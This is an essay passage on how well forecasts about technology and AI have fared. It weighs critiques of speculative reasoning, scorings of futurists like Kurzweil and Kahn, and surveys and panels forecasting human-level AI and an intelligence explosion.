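Vinge, to his credit, said what would count against his forecast. If the Singularity was not going to happen, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would fail to automate increasingly complex chip design. Transistor counts kept doubling after that, so by that measure progress did not level off when he said it would. In the 1998 debate, he ranked a very fast takeoff as the most likely outcome. He ranked no Singularity second, because people might never learn to manage complex software. He gave no percentages, so we can't tell how much more likely he thought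 the first outcome was.

### Nordmann's "if and then"

Vinge at least kept his forecast separate from its consequences, but Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, thought that much writing about future technology mixed the two. He criticised writing on the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement for a recurring pattern he called "if and then". A sentence opens with a possible development and continues with a consequence that needs attention now, and by the end the reader no longer treats the development as merely possible.

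His clearest example is about ageing. It is fair to say that if we could ever make people immortal, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the shortened version, which drops the "if", anyone who doubts that research will soon stop ageing is already complicit in murder, whether or not the research is likely to work.

Nordmann found a similar slide in draft minutes from a workshop on connecting brains to computers. Paralysed patients could spell out words at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and at 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the minutes, "a similar rate of progress" might bring the speed of natural speech by 2020. That phrase could mean two very different things. If the rate kept rising by 9.5 bits a minute each year, patients in 2020 would manage about 22 letters a minute, far short of speech. If it kept multiplying by twenty every four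 years, they would reach 150 words a minute by about 2013. Nordmann's own objection was more basic. He doubted that any trend led from controlling a device by concentration to communicating thoughts, because nobody had shown that a thought is an object located in one person's brain.

Arguments about an intelligence explosion can likewise lead readers to treat a possibility as a fact, as in "If AI systems can do all AI research, progress will run out of control, so governments must act before it does." A reader who accepts the conditional may come to believe that progress will run out of control, although the sentence gives no reason to think that AI systems will be able to do all AI research. Nordmann contrasted this kind of reasoning with the response to global warming, where the public and politicians satisfied themselves that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, before looking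 for ways to stop it.

Nordmann's examples included artificial intelligence. Bostrom had written in 2006 that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption that could well be false, and that it was therefore important to consider the alternative. Nordmann accused him of treating the two outcomes as equally likely merely because neither was certain, and of shifting the burden of proof onto doubters as creationists do. The charge is partly unfair, because readers can consider a possibility, as Bostrom asked, without thinking it as likely as not. But he gave no probability in that passage, and readers could take "could well" to mean almost any number.

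The usual reply to Nordmann is that people can prepare for an event without predicting it, as a family does when it insures its house against fire. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening and would cost a thousand times as much as a precaution that reliably prevents it, the precaution is worth ten times its price on average. Someone can therefore take an intelligence explosion seriously while expecting it not to happen.

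I think this reply succeeds against any rule that people should ignore remote possibilities. It does not excuse the slide, because the calculation depends on the 1%, which a writer who drops the "if" no longer uses. The reply also assumes that the precaution works, which is hard to know for a technology that nobody has seen. *Technological revolutions* (Bostrom, 2007) lists the unpredictability of long-term effects among the difficulties of judging such technologies early. Nordmann's worry that ethical concern is a scarce resource also remains, since time spent on one remote danger is unavailable for other remote dangers or present harms. Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, took a middle position. He accepted speculation about future technology, provided that writers make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on.

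### Experts on a machine that does not exist

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, argue that technical experts are less qualified than policymakers assume to give probabilities about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks. AGI is still hypothetical, so experts can't examine one the way an aircraft engineer can examine an aircraft, and detailed knowledge of today's systems can't establish what AGI will be like.

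They trace the disagreement between believers and sceptics to three questions they consider non-technical. Is non-biological intelligence possible, and could we recognise it? How far ahead can technology reasonably be predicted? Will innovation speed up, hold steady or stall? On the last question, they argue that progress will run away if new ideas grow faster than bottlenecks, the obstacles that hold up progress elsewhere, and stagnate if bottlenecks grow faster. They conclude that believers in imminent AGI carry a heavy burden because they need favourable answers to all three questions.

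The believer has somewhat less to prove than this suggests. Fisher and Severini require the believer to argue that technology will keep progressing exponentially. But steady progress would also reach human-level AI eventually, and only the explosion requires acceleration. The last question is also not purely philosophical, since they use economic data on research productivity to discuss it. As Chalmers noted, a forecast of what machines will do doesn't depend on whether they have genuine intelligence.

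Their point about who gets counted as an expert is harder to answer. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* relied on surveys in which about 68% of respondents came from conferences run by the people conducting the poll. Researchers who think AGI is a silly topic are less likely to attend such a conference or answer such a survey. Some of the agreement among respondents may therefore result from who attended and responded.

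Specialists in forecasting are not obviously more reliable. Theodore Modis, a prominent critic of singularity forecasts, has said that he has probably fitted more S-curves, which rise quickly and then level off, than anyone in history. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72% of the population. In the United States it is now about 92%. Modis had presented the figure as notional, and one miss does not discredit a method, but his experience with S-curves did not enable him to predict where this one would level off.

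It helps to consult experts on one claim at a time. People who build AI systems know which research tasks the systems fail at and why, so their views on the next year or two of automation deserve weight. Economists know more about how research output responds to extra researchers. Neither group has observed what happens when the researchers are machines that can be copied. Fisher and Severini want more political theorists, epistemologists and philosophers of history, science and technology in the discussion. These scholars may well notice assumptions that engineers overlook, but the paper offers no evidence that they would predict more accurately when an invention will arrive.

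## How futurists justified their predictions and how often they were right

Nobody can yet score a forecast of an intelligence explosion, but several researchers have scored hundreds of predictions about other technologies after their deadlines passed. The published hit rates range from 3% to 94%, and much of that spread comes from who scored the predictions and what rules they used.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

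Herman Kahn became known as a nuclear strategist at RAND, the research arm of the United States Air Force, and in 1961 he co-founded a think tank, the Hudson Institute. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the most respected works of professional futurism. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century.

They were confident because they expected the basic trends of Western society to continue for at least 33 years, and because they relied on expert opinion. For each item, they wrote, "a responsible opinion can be found to argue a great likelihood" of success before 2000, and they said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. This is a weak test, because almost any research project has some respectable person who is optimistic about it. A list compiled this way collects the most hopeful opinion on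 each subject.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts score each item on the list from 1 ("Bingo"), for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5 ("What?"), for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. A score of 3 meant "Not Yet". An item passed if its average score was 2 or lower, so innovations that were merely late failed. About 45% of the items passed. The experts gave their best marks to items such as the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

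About 80% of the predictions in computing and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Albright attributed this difference to trends that were already visible in 1967 and continued afterward. Computers and communications equipment were getting steadily better and cheaper.

Although AI is a computing technology, the 80% success rate for computing predictions is little evidence of skill at predicting an intelligence explosion. Lasers, satellites and business computers all existed in 1967, and the best-rated predictions were that they would become cheaper, more common and more useful. A forecaster could get these right by expecting existing trends to continue. An intelligence explosion requires progress to become much faster than the existing trend.

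In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been in their list of 100 forecasts. He noticed that they followed it with 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Those odds, from 1:5 to 5:1, correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%. The 100 forecasts should therefore have had probabilities above 83%, which fits the reading that Kahn and Wiener expected 90 to 95% of them to come true.

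On that reading, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. Giving every item a 90% chance when 45% come true produces a Brier score of 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by claiming no knowledge and giving every item 50%.

Muehlhauser also considered a gentler interpretation, in which "a great likelihood" meant anything from 65 to 90%, but Kahn and Wiener would still have been overconfident. A more serious difficulty is that their book disclaims any attempt to predict particular aspects of the future. They wrote that uncertainty usually becomes very large beyond five or ten years, and that the most probable of a thousand possible futures may still be quite improbable. Muehlhauser thought these warnings applied to their broad scenarios and not to the list. If so, they understood the uncertainty but ignored it when they made specific predictions.

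### Kurzweil's law and his marks

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed to have found a "law of accelerating returns", under which technology improves exponentially because each generation supplies better tools for making the next. Any single technology eventually stops improving, but Kurzweil expected inventors always to find a replacement, so that technology as a whole would keep improving.

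Kurzweil also thought that the rate of growth was itself rising. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, it rises about a thousandfold over two decades. If the doubling time drops to one year for the second decade, it rises nearly 33,000-fold. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) describes how he fitted biological evolution, technology before and after the computer, and future AI to the same exponential. His law of accelerating returns is close to Good's argument applied to all of history, with engineers and their tools in place of the machine that designs its successor.

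A forecaster can use a law this general to answer any specific objection. Kurzweil predicted that researchers would reverse-engineer the human brain and build an AI able to pass as human by 2029. Neuroscientists and AI researchers objected that nobody had more than a faint idea of how to do this. According to science journalist John Rennie's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), Kurzweil dismissed such objections because he expected accelerating technology to remove the obstacles.

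Even a correct curve for computing power would not give dates for particular products, since it can't show whether people will want displays built into their glasses. Outside computing, there was sometimes no exponential trend to extrapolate. In a 2001 essay on the law of accelerating returns, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year and would grow by more than a year every year within ten years. American life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years annually, and its growth did not accelerate.

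Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009 in enough detail for its predictions to be scored. Rennie reported that Kurzweil first counted 108 predictions and rated 94% of them correct: 89 entirely and 13 essentially, meaning that they would come true within a few years. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil later reviewed his predictions for 2009 again, this time counting 147. *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, a blog post by another futurist, gives the totals as 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86%. The blogger found Kurzweil's assessment essentially sound, and had scored their own forecasts from the 1990s in much the same way, with 66% correct and 22% essentially correct.

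Armstrong divided Kurzweil's book into 172 predictions and recruited volunteers to mark them on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine volunteers who worked with him directly marked 42% as true or weakly true and 46% as false or weakly false. For a separate group recruited through a volunteering website, the figures were 30% and 57%. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own record.

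Kurzweil gave himself higher marks partly because he interpreted his predictions generously. He had predicted that displays in eyeglasses would project images into users' eyes, and counted this as correct because some such displays existed, arguing that he had never said they would be common. He had also predicted that people would commonly use translation software on the telephone, and defended this by pointing to smartphone apps released at the end of 2009. Rennie objected that such readings leave the predictions with very little content. In 2005 Kurzweil had told an audience that computers would "disappear" by 2010. If he meant only that phones and other small devices would take over some of their functions, this was already happening when he said it.

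The volunteers may have been too strict, since people who do not follow technology closely can mark a prediction false because they have never heard of the product. But this could hardly explain the whole gap between 42% and 86%.

In a second exercise, 34 volunteers assessed 105 statements from Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 in the same book. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that they found 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. The share rated true or weakly true was 24%, down from 42% in the first exercise, which covered predictions made half as far ahead. The volunteers unanimously rated five predictions false, all of them about virtual reality or three-dimensional telephone calls.

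Some of Kurzweil's defenders say that he is right about what will happen but ten years early. If so, most of the predictions he made in 1999 for 2019 should come true by 2029, but if technology moves at half the speed he expected, they should come true around 2039. Anyone using his dates could easily correct a constant ten-year error by adding ten years, whereas an error about speed grows the further ahead he predicts.

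Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 looks much stronger in 2026 than it did when experts dismissed it. He has bet the software pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 on it. However, the progress that improved his chances came from language models trained on huge amounts of text, not from reverse-engineering the brain, so he may turn out to be right about the performance even though he was wrong about the invention that made it possible.

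### Three science fiction writers and a verdict of "fine"

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. Sceptics had answered that nobody can predict events so far ahead. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022), he commissioned Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of science fiction. He wanted a sample of people who had become famous for something other than their predictions, whereas Kurzweil and Kahn had become famous partly for theirs.

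Arb ignored their fiction and collected 475 files containing about a third of their non-fiction. It extracted the predictions and hired people to mark each one as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. The markers also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to extrapolate from). Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

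Excluding ambiguous cases, Asimov was right on 44% of his predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, Clarke on 47% and Heinlein on 32%. Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on telephone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke predicted in 1949 that robot explorers would be all over Mars by about 1983.

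The three writers offered no probabilities and little reasoning. Karnofsky still thought that their results were "fine", and that modern forecasts about AI, which rest on surveys, long reports and training in calibration, should do better. He agreed that past futurists were overconfident, but he didn't think this meant they couldn't make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. He read several studies as showing hit rates of 40 to 50%.

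In the past, putting more effort into forecasts has not clearly made them more accurate. Kahn and Wiener drew on five years of work at a research institute and were right about 45% of the time, roughly as often as two novelists who made predictions in essays. The lists of predictions differ in difficulty, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that the institute's work improved accuracy. A commenter on Karnofsky's post guessed that serious-looking reports might do somewhat worse than the novelists, because consultancies and think tanks have an incentive to look respectable as well as to be right. Nobody in the discussion had the figures to test this.

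Later in 2022 a much stricter reviewer reached nearly the opposite verdict. The reviewer began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and the best score for anyone with enough clear predictions to mark was 10%. Kurzweil got 4 of 59 right (7%). The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on the part of his 1997 book *Visions* that the reviewer marked. Kaku had based his confidence on interviews with more than 150 scientists, and had criticised other futurists for relying on their own narrow viewpoints.

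### Why the marks differ so much

Vague wording accounts for part of the disagreement. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb marked this as incorrect, and a commenter on Karnofsky's post objected that Sputnik went up eight years later. Arb's data collector replied that Heinlein had been discussing retirement on the Moon, so he must have meant space travel for ordinary people. The commenter also challenged Arb's decision to mark as correct Heinlein's prediction that a giant electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, and the collector agreed to change it to ambiguous. The collector also agreed that most of the entries fall far short of modern forecasting questions, which are written so that the outcome will be clear.

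Markers must then decide how to count near misses. Karnofsky left them out of his percentages. Across the three writers, Arb counted 171 correct predictions, 218 incorrect and 69 ambiguous or nearly right. The hit rate is 44% if the last group is excluded and 37% if it is counted as wrong. The strict reviewer judged predictions as written and generally counted near misses as wrong, but occasionally gave half credit.

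Kurzweil's score for his 2019 predictions depends heavily on how the marks are counted. The volunteers' marks give 12% if only "true" counts as a hit, and 24% if "weakly true" is generously included. The strict reviewer preferred to average all the marks for each prediction, and found that only 3 of the 105 averages (3%) rounded to "true". That low figure is partly a product of the method, because with dozens of markers a prediction can average near the top of the scale only if almost everybody agrees. For the same reason, averaging also cuts the share of plainly false predictions from 52% to about 30%.

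The percentage also depends on how finely a text is divided into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list treated this as two predictions, so a marker who judged the first false and the second true gave Kurzweil one hit out of two. A stricter marker could count the whole sentence as a single miss.

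Easy predictions can raise anybody's score. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told volunteers to ignore how specific or trivial a prediction was, so "People will breath oxygen" would count as true. The statement with the best average mark was that a human underclass would still be an issue. Heinlein's correct predictions included one that nobody would travel through time. In Arb's two hardest categories, only one of his 17 resolved predictions was correct, compared with 10 of 21 for Asimov and 14 of 24 for Clarke. Easy predictions therefore explain much of Heinlein's score, but not of Asimov's or Clarke's. However, the markers rated difficulty decades afterwards, when it is hard to remember what once seemed unlikely.

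A forecaster can almost always be right by choosing safe questions. The economist Bryan Caplan has reported winning all 23 of his settled public bets, mostly by betting against people who had made extreme claims. This strategy is good for exposing overconfidence, but someone who uses it will never predict a large change until it is nearly certain.

The results also depend on which forecasters are assessed. A commenter on Karnofsky's post suggested that science fiction writers whose futures soon looked ridiculous would have been less likely to join the Big Three. Another noted that Asimov was already a well-known futurist who often discussed the future on television. The strict reviewer's sample may have the opposite bias, since people get onto a list of famous futurists partly by saying startling things. The reviewer also chose some better forecasters from memory, including the programmer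 Steve Yegge, who got about half of his nine predictions from 2004 right. Yegge was predicting developments in his own field, mostly five to ten years ahead. The reviewer took this as a sign that detailed knowledge helps, but anyone who picks successful forecasters from memory will find something they had in common, whether or not it explains their success. Steve Ballmer had detailed knowledge as head of Microsoft, yet he wrongly predicted that the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market.

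A forecast of an intelligence explosion should usually count as correct only if every part of it comes true. Such a forecast combines several claims, and some of them would be true if AI sped up research for a few years and then stalled. A lenient grader might call that forecast "weakly true", even though no explosion had happened.

### Larger samples and longer horizons

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reported much better results. Kott and Perconti, working at the US Army Research Laboratory, gathered 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a think-tank report and an adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts in their areas of expertise. A forecast counted as entirely true if the system had passed its final tests, was on sale or was in use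 anywhere in the developed world, even experimentally. The scientists could also give partial credit.

The average mark was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65. The gap resembles the one Albright found between computing and everything else. Kott and Perconti suspected that it reflected differences in how mature the technologies were, but they did not claim to know.

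Other scoring rules would also have changed their result. The figure is 81% if a mark of at least 0.5 counts as a hit, and 89% if a forecast only has to point to a promising line of research. Their procedure was harsh in that they turned "it is possible that X" into "X will be available by 2020", but lenient in that one experimental system anywhere could make a forecast true. They had also discarded statements too vague to mark, and most futurists' books contain many of these. The paper appeared in 2018, so some of the misses still had two years to come true.

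Kott and Perconti describe a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues that found much lower success rates, about 38% for forecasts of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. Each forecast named a year and counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of that year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2010 would succeed if the event happened between 2004 and 2016. If it happened in 2002, Fye and colleagues would count the forecast as a miss, but it would be a hit for Kott and Perconti, who asked only whether the technology existed by the deadline. This difference could explain much of the gap between 14% and 76%, although the two samples also covered different technologies.

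Some smaller studies found that long-range forecasts did well. In 1981 a panel considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen within 30 years and nine would not. When Parente and Anderson-Parente checked in 2011, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about once in twenty attempts. This is encouraging, but 18 predictions are too few to support a firm conclusion.

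The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied experts' forecasts of political and economic events and found that their accuracy fell towards chance as the forecast horizon approached five years. In *Superforecasting*, he wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict such events ten years ahead, apart from very obvious ones and occasional lucky guesses. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, compares his limit of roughly five years with Moore's law, which was a good guide to progress in chips for nearly fifty years.

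Both can be true because they concern different kinds of question. A revolution may depend on one street protest at the right moment, while the density of chips reflects the work of thousands of engineers, whose individual successes and failures largely average out. An intelligence explosion might follow measurable trends in computing in its early stages, but its timing could also depend on a law, a war or a decision by a few companies, which are the kinds of events that Tetlock's experts predicted badly.

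The table brings the main results together. The figures for Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein leave out ambiguous cases.

| Predictions | Horizon | Number | Hit rate | Who scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener | 33 years | 100 | about 45% | Albright's eight experts |
| Kurzweil for 2009 | 10 years | 147 | 86% | Kurzweil |
| Kurzweil for 2009 | 10 years | 172 | 42% | Armstrong's nine direct volunteers |
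| Kurzweil for 2009 | 10 years | 172 | 30% | Volunteers from a website |
| Kurzweil for 2019 | 20 years | 105 | 24% | 34 volunteers |
| Kurzweil, several dates | varied | 59 | 7% | One strict reviewer |
| Asimov | 30 years or more | 52 | 44% | Arb Research |
| Clarke | 30 years or more | 277 | 47% | Arb Research |
| Heinlein | 30 years or more | 60 | 32% | Arb Research |
| Mental health care | 30 years | 18 | 72% | Parente and Anderson-Parente |
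| Military technology | 20–29 years | 81 | 76% | Kott and Perconti's ten scientists |
| Technology events | over 10 years | – | 14% | Fye and colleagues |

An average of the hit rates would have no clear meaning. The people who scored the predictions asked different questions, such as whether a technology existed by a deadline, whether it arrived near a stated year and whether a prediction was true exactly as written. The predictions themselves range from the continued existence of poverty to convincing virtual touch. Many also depend on each other. If chip progress stalls, predictions of cheaper chips, faster laptops and better speech recognition may all fail together, so a hundred such predictions carry much less information than a hundred independent ones.

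Comparing predictions within a single study is safer, because the same people score them by the same rule. Fye and colleagues found that predictions were less accurate the further ahead they looked. Albright, like Kott and Perconti, found that forecasters did better on information technology than on other subjects. Both patterns would favor a forecast of an intelligence explosion in the next few years, but none of these studies tested predictions that progress would suddenly become much faster.

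*Forecasting AI Progress* lists as an open question whether people who are well calibrated over short periods are also well calibrated over long ones. According to Karnofsky, the main lesson of Muehlhauser's 2019 survey of the evidence on long-range forecasting was that the record of past futurists is hard to judge. For example, there is no poll from 1967 showing how likely other experts thought each innovation on Kahn and Wiener's list was, so nobody can tell whether a hit rate of 45% took any skill.

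These studies also miss most of the errors that sceptics make. They count how many predictions that something would happen came true, so they leave out people who expected nothing new. Kott and Perconti did not count technologies that arrived without anyone in their sample predicting them, though they considered such failures as serious as false alarms. The hit rates in the table also exclude mistakes such as a 1987 report in *The New York Times* that the vision of Americans reading the news and paying bills on home computers had "proved illusory".

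## What AI researchers and forecasting panels have predicted

AI researchers have been forecasting their field's progress since it got its name in 1955. For decades they expected human-level machines much too early, but in recent years they and professional forecasters have expected particular achievements later than they came.

### The first forecasts and Dreyfus's objection

John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a funding proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They wanted ten people to spend two months working on machines that would use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these. The field's goals therefore included self-improvement ten years before Good's paper.

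In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written a program that proved theorems in logic, predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs by then. The chess prediction came true in 1997, about 30 years late. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. In 1967 Minsky expected researchers to largely solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation.

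The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked these forecasts in a 1965 report for RAND and later in a book, *What Computers Can't Do*. He observed that when researchers got a program to work on a simple version of a problem, they assumed it was the first step along a continuous path to human intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. The monkey is closer to the Moon, but it can't get there by climbing taller trees.

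Dreyfus also thought AI programs lacked the bodily skill and common sense that people use to understand a situation, and he doubted that anyone could write these down as rules for a computer. Many programs of the time did stall when researchers moved them from toy problems to realistic ones.

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) compared the Dartmouth forecast with Dreyfus's predictions. They called the Dartmouth forecast wildly inaccurate, but thought it would have looked like the most reliable estimate available at the time, since it came from leading researchers writing about their own subject. Dreyfus turned out to be the better forecaster, even though he was an outsider and hostile enough to the field that few people in it listened to him.

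However, Dreyfus's objection doesn't by itself show that a given step leads nowhere. The Wright brothers' first flight covered only 37 metres, but it was a step towards crossing the Atlantic. To judge whether a step is progress towards a goal, one needs an account of what lies between them. Dreyfus had such an account, but only parts of it have held up. Language models now display a good deal of common sense, which they learned from text without anyone writing it down as rules.

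The objection still applies to forecasts of an intelligence explosion. An AI system that writes most of a company's code may be well on the way to doing the company's research. Alternatively, choosing what to research may require an ability that doesn't develop as the system gets better at coding.

### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 257 published predictions about AI, going back to 1950, because a few famous quotations could give a misleading picture of the early forecasts. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected the predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of these 95 to a single year, roughly the year by which the predictor thought there was an even chance of success, and counted how many years after the prediction it fell.

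More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were made. This was true in the 1960s and again in the 2000s. If forecasters were converging on a real date, the predicted wait should get shorter as that date approaches. Someone who expects AI in 2040 should predict a wait of 60 years in 1980 and 20 years in 2020. Armstrong and Sotala suspected that predictors favor 20 years because it is soon enough to make the work exciting but far enough away that nobody will hold them to it soon.

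Sound reasoning can produce predictions that stay a constant distance away. Someone who thinks a breakthrough has a steady chance of about 3.5% a year will always put the even-odds date 20 years off. But the same person should lower that 3.5% as decades pass without a breakthrough, which would push the date further off, and the predictions as a whole do not show that drift.

Experts and non-experts made similar predictions about when human-level AI would arrive. Both groups' predictions clustered around the same number of years ahead, and both resembled predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was consistent with research on expertise, which finds that experts judge well when they face similar cases repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Astronomers get that feedback when they predict eclipses, but human-level AI has never arrived, so its forecasters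 have no earlier cases to learn from.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau claim, which is often used to dismiss optimists. According to this claim, named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, people predict that a wonderful technology will arrive just in time for them to benefit from it. Maes had noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds into computers tended to expect the technology shortly before they would turn 70. Armstrong and Sotala assumed that each predictor would live to 80 and compared the predicted year of AI with the predictor's expected year of death. If the claim were true, the predicted dates would cluster shortly before the expected deaths, but they were scattered widely on both sides, so the claim did not hold in this data set.

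MIRI pointed out in a 2013 review that people who think AI is imminent are more likely to publish a prediction than people who think it is distant, which biases the collection. The 95 predictions come only from people who chose to give a date, so they may not reflect what researchers in general believed. The bias could also hide a difference between experts and non-experts if the more cautious experts did not publish predictions.

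### Asking researchers directly

A survey can reach people who would never have volunteered a date if it chooses its respondents well, but many early surveys chose theirs poorly. At one conference on human-level machine intelligence, 35 participants answered, and the often-quoted median of 2050 excludes five who doubted that it would ever happen. MIRI thought a 1973 survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie was more representative. When Michie asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, the most common answer was "more than 50 years". Those respondents were right, even though people remember the period for its overconfidence, but their answer set no upper limit on how long it would take.

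The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. All had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to those asked in 2016 and 2022, so the answers can be compared across years.

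About 15% of the researchers contacted took part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked for participation bias in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about observable differences, but it can't rule out that people with strong opinions about the future of AI were more willing to answer, because nobody knows the opinions of those who didn't.

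To gather forecasts of human-level AI, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when every occupation would become fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions concern what is feasible, not what employers would adopt.

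| Even-odds date for | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Machines better at every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation automatable | 2164 | 2116 |

In the 2023 survey, the date by which machines could do every occupation was 69 years later than the date by which they could do every task. It should be no later, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation.

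The two groups may have pictured different things. Before estimating a date for all occupations, respondents considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and were asked to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a specific job that is hard to automate may make full automation seem more remote than thinking about "tasks" in general. Whatever the reason, these experts had no settled date in mind for the survey to record. The claim that "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" relies on one of the two wordings, and the other produced a date of 2116.

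The predicted dates also moved by 13 years for tasks and 48 years for occupations in the twelve months between the two surveys. ChatGPT came out during that time, so the respondents had a good reason to change their minds. But if one year of news can change the dates that much, both must have a wide margin of error.

AI Impacts also asked respondents how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. The argument was that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. More than half chose "about even chance" or higher. "About even" covered 41% to 60%, so this result does not show that most researchers thought an explosion likely. The argument also applies only once AI is doing nearly all the research, so someone who expects that in 2116 could rate it highly without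 expecting to see an explosion.

AI Impacts conducted the newest survey in its series in December 2024 and published the results in 2026. The respondents had not seen any of the systems that now write most of the code at AI companies, so their answers predate the period that recent forecasters find most persuasive.

### Panels that have met their deadlines

Most of these dates are too far away to check yet. Forecasts of how AI will perform on particular tests can be checked sooner, and many have underestimated its progress.

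At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, David Levy asked participants when a program would beat the human world champion. According to MIRI, one of the 43 gave the correct year, 1997. Another 13 guessed too early, 28 guessed too late, and one said never. Eleven of the late guesses were for 2010 or beyond. Programs had been improving steadily for two decades, and people who extended the trend came very close. The participants knew far more about computer chess than most people, but they seem to have given the trend too little weight.

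In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of progress on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected the best system to solve about 13% of them by mid-2022 and about half by 2025. A Google system solved half of them by mid-2022, about three years earlier than forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute found the same pattern in its 2022 forecasting tournament. The participants included experts on AI and other risks, as well as superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute checked the forecasts that had come due by 2025. An AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The typical superforecaster had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the typical domain expert 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had assigned an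 average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and the experts 24.6%.

Both groups predicted slower progress than occurred, but knowledge of the subject seems to have helped. Superforecasters do well on elections and wars partly because they expect things to continue much as before, and this habit led them to underestimate progress in AI. As with the futurists' predictions, the misses are probably not independent, since anyone who underestimated the spending on training or its effect was likely to miss all four benchmarks. The institute also found no clear relation between participants' accuracy on the questions that had been resolved and how worried they were about AI in the long run, so we can't use the scores to decide which camp to believe about later events.

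The institute runs a standing panel of AI experts called LEAP. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, an AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AGI does arrive before 2100, the median expert gives even odds that it will arrive by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047. Because the 2050 date depends on that condition, the experts' two figures together imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

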